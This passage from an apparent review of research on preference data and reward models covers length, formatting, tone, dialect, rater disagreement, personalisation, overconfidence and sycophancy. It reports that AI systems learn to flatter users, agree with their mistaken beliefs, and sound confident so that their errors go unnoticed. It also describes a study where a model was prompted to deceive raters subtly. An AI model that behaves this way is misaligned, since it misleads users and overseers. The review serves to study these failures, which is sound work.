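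The method that Bu and colleagues propose gives a reward model three outputs. One scores the quality of the answer, q, and another scores its length, l. The third reads only the prompt and sets a weight, p, for how much length should count:

reward = q(prompt, answer) + p(prompt) × l(prompt, answer)

During training, extra loss terms push the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. An answer's total score is its quality score plus p times its length score. Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a short one has 1.3 and 0.5. The short answer scores higher if p is 0.1 (1.35 to 1.20), but the long one does if p is 0.5 (2.00 to 1.55).

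They compared this adaptive method on WebGPT with two uniform corrections: data balancing and ODIN, which scores length separately and then discards that score.

| Reward model | Overall agreement with raters | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
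| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and conclude that uniform correction fails on prompts where length matters, but the column can't establish this. They classed a pair as length-sensitive only because the rater chose the longer answer, and the rater may have chosen it because it was correct. A rule that always picks the longer answer would therefore make no errors on these pairs. A corrected model may do worse on them only because it has stopped using that shortcut, as Zhao and colleagues argue about a similar test of their own.

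The overall figures are better evidence. Uniform correction lowered agreement with raters by three to four percentage points, while the adaptive method raised it by one. With two other base models, the adaptive method agreed with raters slightly less often than the uncorrected reward model did, but still more often than both uniform corrections. Agreement with raters isn't conclusive, though, because their choices reflect any unjustified preference they have for longer answers.

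A separate test with Reddit data supports the idea that the right weight for length varies. Bu and colleagues compared forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and found that people's ratings followed length more closely in some than in others. The adaptive model's reliance on length matched these differences better than ODIN's did.

The policy trained with the uncorrected reward model wrote answers averaging 261 tokens. With the adaptive reward model, the average was 228 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred these answers in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 28%, while the rest were ties. With the reward model trained on balanced data, the average fell to 125 tokens, and GPT-4o preferred these answers in only 25% of comparisons, against 45% for the uncorrected policy's. If GPT-4o favors long answers, that could exaggerate the balanced-data policy's loss, but it would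 have worked against the adaptive policy.

Uniform correction sometimes works. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the ordinary policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. When they did the same with RLCD, the win rate was 44%. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that strong length bias doesn't appear with every model and dataset.

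The size of the correction may also need to depend on the answer's length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to reward against length and found that reward rose steeply among short answers, flattened among longer ones, and sometimes dipped slightly for the longest. With a curve like this, a fixed penalty per word would be too small for short answers and too large for long ones.

### How long users want answers to be

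Some reward models no longer favour length. Fein and colleagues found that four newer ones chose the correct solution to a maths problem less often when it was the wordier option. LLM judges can still favour longer answers. In one set of medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list.

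Evidence suggests that people want particular kinds of detail and dislike having to search for it. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 American caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers about children's infections. The most common complaint was excessive length (120 of 415 negative comments), followed closely by lack of detail (116). The most common praise was that an answer went straight to the point.

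The complaints are compatible, because caregivers who wanted more detail were often missing something specific, such as how long to wait before seeing a doctor, where a claim came from, or the reason for a recommendation. Consistent with this, overall satisfaction rose with caregivers' satisfaction with an answer's depth, but had no clear relationship with their satisfaction with its breadth. For a caregiver with a sick child, a paragraph on when to go to hospital can be more useful than a list of every possible cause.

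People also differ in how much they value length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to AI answers in late 2023. Length was one of the features associated with higher ratings, although the survey of people's priorities had not mentioned it. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight when rating, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Half of the answers were 57 words or shorter, so a preference for the longer ones is little evidence of whether people want 500 words. Much of the early evidence has this limitation. WebGPT's answers averaged only 100 tokens before training, and an answer that short may well benefit from additions that would be padding in a longer one.

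Asking people directly about length can be misleading, as asking about urgency was in the email study. In a small study of health chatbots, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants were more likely to report scanning long answers for the relevant parts than reading them through. But when interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers. They may just have liked knowing the detail was there.

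Few studies have examined how length affects users, and they don't support a simple rule. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether an AI's reasoning was correct. When it was wrong, participants had an estimated 54% chance of noticing with medium-length explanations, compared with 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. The sample was small, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the longest explanation had only 150 words.

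A 2026 study of AI tutoring, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, found that students showed less understanding after longer replies. They showed more understanding after replies that elaborated on an idea concretely, even when the analysis controlled for length. Badly confused students may prompt longer replies, so the length may not have caused their lack of understanding.

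Making every answer short would also cause problems. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and found that all five left out critical information more often when a line added to the assistant's memory said that the user preferred short, simple answers. The share of answers with such omissions rose from 16% to 64% for the worst model and from 4% to 12% for the best. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. One remedy was to have the model first list the essential points without seeing the user's preferences, then write a simple answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction not to leave out anything important.

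Users can also set the length themselves. In the *Shorter and Simpler* experiment, 194 people discussed health topics with Google's Gemini. The option to make answers shorter or longer gave participants a greater sense of control, which was associated with higher satisfaction. Some of the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study wanted a brief answer first, with the chance to ask for more. "It's not like the user only gets one chance to ask a question," one of them said. A rater comparing two finished answers usually can't ask for more, and so has a reason to prefer the one that covers everything.

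## Formatting, formality and tone: how tastes differ between groups of raters

Style is harder to study than length because researchers don't know in advance which of its many possible features matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method called WIMHF that finds these features in the preference data itself. They applied it to seven datasets and found that the same style can help an answer with one group of raters and hurt it with another.

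### Finding the features behind the choices

The researchers convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a vector that captures how the answers differ, but its individual numbers have no readable meaning. To break the vector into readable parts, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reduces a vector to a few active features and approximately rebuilds it from them. Theirs has 32 features for each dataset, and an average of four are active for a given pair. With so few features available, each tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

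Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the answers differ. A second language model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep a feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's actual values.

Up to this point the method makes no use of the raters' choices. The last step is a regression that predicts them:

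P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts the choice with length held fixed. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate between pairs where answer A shows more of the feature and pairs where answer B does.

A dataset can reveal raters' taste for a feature only if its answers vary in that feature. Participants in PRISM (ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries) and Community Alignment (five countries) received the same instruction to discuss their values with an AI. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model for four answers reflecting "diverse values", and these differ more in content (*Cultivating Pluralism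 In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

The features capture much of what is predictable about raters' choices. They score 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, but 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, so some of the matches are probably coincidence.

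### Liked in one place, disliked in another

| Dataset | Raters | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to the comparison site | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Participants in five countries | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| PRISM | Participants from 75 countries | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Informal language or slang | +7 |
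| Reddit | Reddit users | Anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The method learned the features in each row separately for that dataset. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Raters generally liked direct answers and structured layouts but disagreed about tone. Flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit and Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it, which was the largest of the 12 effects in that dataset.

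This doesn't show that PRISM participants are more formal people than Arena voters, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. PRISM encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to annoy, and the Reddit replies were written by other people. The same person might enjoy slang on Reddit and dislike it from an assistant discussing their faith.

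Comparing raters within Community Alignment gives better evidence that people themselves differ, because they all had the same task. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary from rater to rater and found that raters differed most, by far, in whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and developers who train on the average will get that group's preference wrong.

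The researchers stress that the effects are correlations, and some are misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. But 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and after reading the pairs, the researchers found a likelier explanation than the raters' politics, which was that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to mark it down everywhere, including for a user who wants a greener way to travel. The short descriptions are also approximate. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the results apply to conversations where taste matters most.

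Some of the conflicts concern safety as well as style. HH-RLHF raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests (−14 points), while the largest effect on Arena was a dislike of refusals (−31 points). Developers often mix such datasets, so they train the reward model on contradictory preferences. Movva and colleagues overrode Arena voters by reversing the labels on 1,000 pairs where the voters had favoured unsafe answers. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test then rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no clear loss in its other abilities.

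### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares people's formatting preferences with GPT-4's. In about 50,000 human votes on Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. The gaps were wider among answers that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark: 42.8% against 16.8% for bold text, and 61.7% against 50.0% for lists. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the researchers say people did not.

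These counts can't show that formatting caused the votes, because better models may also format more. The researchers therefore built counterfactual pairs, two versions of the same answer that differ in only one feature. With 200 pairs for each feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%, counting ties as half. They didn't give these pairs to people, so the evidence of a bias is much stronger for GPT-4 than for human raters.

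The French analysis *What Wins a Vote?* goes further towards isolating human taste, because its estimates account for which model wrote each answer. When lists were considered alone, an answer that used them one standard deviation more than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning. After the analysis also accounted for other formatting, length and language, the figure fell to 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance. The figure for bold text fell from 27.0% to 11.0%. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time.

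The WIMHF regression controls only for length, so its 19-point effect on Arena may partly reflect other strengths of the models that use the most Markdown (the simple code behind headings, lists and bold text). French and international voters could also differ. In the French data, bold text was much less strongly linked to winning in conversations of several turns. Those users may have read more closely, but people who choose to continue a conversation could also differ in other ways from those who vote at once.

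Adjusting the French rankings for style moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, but the adjusted rankings didn't match outside tests of ability any better. If style were only a distraction, adjusting for it should have improved the match, so some of it may be a sign of quality or something that voters reasonably value.

Even a mild taste for formatting in the ratings matters, because a reward model can pick one up from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed answers containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset, then added a few counterfactual pairs labelled in favour of the formatted version. They trained reward models on the results and measured how often each preferred the formatted version of new pairs:

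| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The added pairs were unusually potent because their answers differed only in formatting, every label favored the same format, and the rest of the data contained no formatted answers to contradict them. Natural preference data are less consistent. Even so, the experiment shows that a dataset can look almost free of a bias and still produce a biased reward model.

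### Word choice

The French voters also tended to prefer answers with more varied vocabulary. The analysis measured variety by counting the different words in each stretch of 50, so the measure is largely independent of answer length. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text, and the figure changed little across versions of the analysis.

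Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward listed possible causes, including the choice of algorithm, the settings used to generate text, and human feedback. They then tested human feedback as a possible cause in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

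Researchers had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before training on human preferences and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 124.9 times against 4.3. The later version had also had other training, such as practice in following instructions, so this comparison alone can't show that ratings caused the difference.

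For a more direct test, they generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They then picked 30 pairs in which the two versions were nearly equal in length but one had many more of the overused words, leaving out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the version with more of the overused words.

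That is a small preference, with a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 0.1. At the β of 0.1 used earlier, the best policy would be only about 2.6 times as likely to write the favoured version. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common, so either training amplifies this preference in other ways or other stages of training contribute.

Most complaints about "delve" have come from readers in the Global North, which suggests a mismatch between raters and users. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters may be younger than other readers, or may take certain words as a sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text. Participants seemed to dislike the most conspicuous vocabulary. They favoured the wordier version 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% when it did. Raters may like a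 word when it is used sparingly but dislike it once they associate it with AI.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions, especially for clarity and excitement and slightly for authenticity, even though they generally expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing. Most tried to guess which text the AI had polished, but weren't very sure.

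### Dialect

Reward models may also serve some users worse because of how those users write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 test items from mainstream American English into African American Language. They then compared how often 17 reward models scored the preferred answer higher in each version. All 17 did worse on the translated text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

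A reward model correctly gave a higher score to a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was written in mainstream English. When the same request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the higher score went to an answer that supplied a PIN.

All the models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American Language than to the originals. But the translation rules may have produced awkward text, since speakers had rated its naturalness at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored it lower, and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts came without prompts, whereas reward models normally score answers to prompts. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found that reward models' preferences were unstable. The models gave higher scores to isolated words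 found only in African American Language, but penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop in accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

It is also unclear whether the problem starts with raters' tastes, because reward models may just have seen too little of the dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) found recognisable dialect features in only 0.81% and 0.64% of prompts in two public preference datasets.

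Kou and colleagues also studied whether models reply in the user's variety of English. They gave models the same requests in several varieties and scored the replies on a scale where 0 means the variety made no difference and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. For British spelling, one model scored 0.171 before further training, 0.120 after learning from example answers, and 0.058 after training on preferences with DPO. Its score for African American Language started at only 0.022 and fell to nearly zero.

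Nearly everyone therefore gets Standard English, but training favoured some varieties over others. The researchers wrote two versions of each reply, one matching the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much DPO changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American Language and Singlish in all ten model families. They designed this adjusted test after seeing some of the data, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. Training on example answers showed the same pattern, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

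Matching the user's dialect is not always an improvement. Some speakers may find the imitation insulting, and Kou and colleagues say the dialect's speakers should decide whether it is appropriate. When the researchers added many preference pairs that rewarded dialect replies, a small model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. As with length, a correction that depended on the prompt worked better. It used pairs that rewarded matching the user's level of dialect and penalised using dialect with everyone else.

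### What pooling does to a divided group

When raters disagree, a standard reward model still gives each answer a single score. Suppose raters from two groups compare a list with paragraphs that have the same content:

| | Share of raters | Choose the list | Score gap that fits (list minus paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 90% | +2.20 |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | −1.39 |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% | +0.49 |

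The pooled score predicts that a rater will choose the list 62% of the time, which is wrong for both groups. In the earlier example, the same 62% led a policy to write lists almost every time. Group B would then nearly always get lists, even though its raters want paragraphs in four cases out of five.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects ratings but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Here, that information is the rater's group. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot's users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

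Suppose, for example, that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average. But if each user chooses the answer that is better for them, 80% of choices will favor leaving the information out, and the reward model will score the answer 1.39 points lower with it than without it.

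With more than two options, the result also depends on which answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of options is compared equally often, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank a list first, paragraphs second and a table third, while 40% rank paragraphs first, the table second and the list third. The list beats each of the other formats 60% of the time. Paragraphs beat the list only 40% of the time but always beat the table, so they average 70% and rank first. Without the table in the data, the list would rank first, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

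Raters can't show a preference for an answer they were never offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries hand-picked answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country, so training a separate model for each country would still pool people who disagree. The English answers of 21 language models covered the values of only 41% of participants. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included one reflecting traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

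Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that raters may disagree for a hidden reason. In the example above, the developer would see from the range that the list is divisive, but not whether the next user belongs to group A or group B.

### Whether personalisation solves the problem

An obvious way to handle these differences is to learn each user's tastes separately. The largest test of this with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after giving ratings for PRISM, 530 participants from 52 countries returned to talk with four versions of Llama without knowing which was which.

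| Version | Favourite after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Also adapted to the participant's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the pooled preferences of a diverse group produced three-quarters of the gain in ratings, and adapting to the individual added only 1.5 points. This small addition can be consistent with the evidence that people differ, because pooled training can already adapt to the prompt, and what people ask about reflects some of what they want.

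Giving the model a description of the user made its answers less likely to be chosen, largely because they were shorter. First answers averaged 262 characters when the model had a description, 306 from the standard model and 355 from the two trained versions. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personalised model kept some advantage after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. Because all these answers were very short, the experiment is weak evidence about tastes in longer ones, where layout matters more.

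Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found even less benefit. They split each user's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, and tested this method on PRISM and Community Alignment. Removing the personal part did not measurably change how well the model predicted new choices, even for users with 250 or more recorded comparisons. The method detected strong differences that the researchers planted in the data, but it might miss weaker tastes or ones that the model represents differently.

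They also found that much of the apparent success of a rival method, LoRe, came from a formatting error. Its released code put brackets and quotation marks around rejected answers but not around chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing the error reduced accuracy on new comparisons from about 98% to about 59%.

Personalising one well-understood feature looks more promising, although the gains so far are small. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the preference for paragraphs or lists, using up to 16 conversations from each rater, and raised predictive accuracy by up to 1.1 points on their scale. This adjustment would matter most to the minority who prefer paragraphs, and it carries little risk of showing people only the political views they already hold.

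Developers could also let users choose their own style. Participants in *PRISM-X* found it more acceptable for a system to use their stated preferences or ratings (74.2 out of 100) than to infer their tastes from data such as demographics or chat history (52.5). Their stated preferences were also fairly stable, with 92% agreeing that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted. Simulating users is less reliable than asking them. When GPT-4o read a participant's conversations and played that person, it identified their favourite model 40.1% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

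Personalised training still rewards whatever pleases the user in the moment. The trained models in *PRISM-X* flattered and agreed with participants more than the standard model did, and acted more like a friend. Participants rated conversations with more of these behaviours higher, even when Kirk and colleagues accounted for length.

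## Confidence and agreement: when raters cannot check the answer

A rater's preference for a confident answer is often a mistake. The rater wants the correct answer, can't easily tell which one it is, and takes confidence as a sign of correctness. Agreement has a similar effect, because an answer that matches what the rater or the user already believes seems more likely to be true. A rater who learned that the confident answer was wrong would probably want to change the label. A rater who chose an answer for its list format would have no such reason, because they could see which answer had the list and the label accurately records their taste.

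These shortcuts do little harm when the answer is easy to check. A rater who notices a wrong date, for example, can mark the answer down however confident it sounds. The shortcuts do the most harm with long documents, unfamiliar subjects and complicated code, where errors are harder to notice.

### How missed errors become a reward for confidence

Suppose a rater compares a confident answer with a hedged one. The rater spots the error in a wrong answer 60% of the time if it is hedged but only 40% of the time if it is confident, and never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. If the rater finds an error in only one answer, they pick the other. Otherwise, they choose at random.

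| Confident answer | Hedged answer | Rater picks the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 50% |
| Correct | Wrong | 80% |
| Wrong | Correct | 30% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60% |

When both answers are wrong, the rater spots only the hedged answer's error 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and only the confident answer's error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The rater decides the other 48% of cases by coin toss, so the confident answer wins 60% of the time overall.

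This rater doesn't value confidence for its own sake, but the labels still favor it. A reward model that accurately predicts these labels would score the confident version of a wrong answer about 0.41 points higher than the less confident version. A policy that can't produce the correct answer can therefore raise its reward by sounding certain.

This bias can be hard to see in the overall figures. If a share e of both kinds of answer is wrong, the rater picks the confident one with probability 0.5 + 0.1e. With 10% of answers wrong, that is 51%, which looks like no preference. A dataset of mostly easy questions can therefore seem unbiased even though raters favor confident answers to the hard ones.

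Real raters who find no error probably favor one answer over the other. Suppose they choose the confident answer 60% of the time. If raters spot 80% of the errors in confident answers, a confident wrong answer beats a correct hedged one in 12% of comparisons. That rises to 36% if they spot 40% of the errors, and to 60% if they spot none.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured something close to these detection rates. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that each group marked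 as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked less than a third as many of them as wrong. If those marks were all correct, the crowdworkers caught roughly 57% of the wrong answers in the cautious group and 9% in the assertive group. This gap is much wider than the one in the example above.

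The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

In a separate test, one group of crowdworkers looked for errors in 900 answers and another group scored the answers' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. The crowdworkers also had trouble separating accuracy from their general impression. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an answer written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

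### Overconfidence in reward models

A reward model can't look anything up either, so it may learn to rely on the same signs. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by ending answers with a line such as "Confidence: 9". They compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the original dataset marked the answer as better or worse. When the researchers put high scores on the worse answers and low scores on the better ones, the models picked the worse answer much more often.

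Raters probably didn't teach the models this preference directly, because preference datasets generally contain few answers with a numerical confidence score, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have generalised from confident wording, but the experiment doesn't establish where the preference came from.

Later work by Fein and colleagues supports the main finding. They tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and all five gave a wrong answer a lower score when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". The phrase also lowered the scores of correct answers.

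The effect on trained policies is less clear. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale after RLHF or DPO. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. They conclude that ordinary RLHF increases this error, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, RLHF reduced the error in nine of 12 comparisons.

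On school maths problems that the model solved step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. These figures suggest that the model's average stated confidence was about 98% before RLHF and close to 100% afterwards. The model was already badly overconfident, and its calibration improved mainly because more of its answers were right. Users still couldn't tell from its stated confidence which answers to doubt.

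In one of their proposed corrections, Leng and colleagues train the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. Both models they tested became better calibrated. But the method relies on raters' choices to indicate which answers are correct. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded certain, the correction would train the reward model to favour confidence in that error.

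### Agreement with the user

AI assistants often tell users they are right when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human ratings encourage this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF preference dataset on 23 features, then used the results to predict which answer raters had chosen. With the other features held fixed, no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

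For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they paired an answer that supported the mistake with one that corrected it:

- The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the supportive answer to a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This isn't strong evidence of sycophancy, because a bare denial gives the user no explanation.
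- When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still chose the supportive answer 45% of the time.
- Five crowdworkers judged each pair of supportive and explained answers, and had instructions not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The supportive answers were unusually persuasive. Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best. The experiment therefore shows how well answers optimized to deceive can fool raters, not how often ordinary answers do. On the other hand, the crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and a user who already holds a belief may be harder to correct.

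A user may be right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They used 41,783 examples from three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

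| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery.

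Arena is the worrying exception, perhaps because its voters judge answers to their own prompts and may not want to hear, for example, that they behaved badly in an argument with a friend. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the type of rater may not explain the difference.

Even appropriate agreement can bias a reward model. If users in a dataset are usually right, raters who reward accuracy will usually choose answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could learn from these choices to favor agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

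Some evidence suggests that people don't prefer sycophantic answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer was more flattering and agreeable than the other. People chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time. Reward models chose it at a similar rate, while LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

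This result is compatible with the study of misconceptions because only that study required raters to know that a persuasive explanation was false. A question about modern art has no factual answer to get wrong, and anyone can recognise a phrase like "your insightful question" as flattery. With only 100 pairs, the test could also have missed a modest preference in either direction. Its judges weren't the people being flattered, unlike the PRISM-X participants, who gave flattering conversations higher ratings.

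Ratings are also only one possible source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Their three tests covered giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and excessive validation in personal advice. After the models had learned from example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

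Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. These results make it unlikely that preference training alone caused the sycophancy in these models, though ratings may have influenced them indirectly, since the example answers may come from models that learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues also found a larger increase after preference training had ended, when one model's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

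### Training answers that persuade

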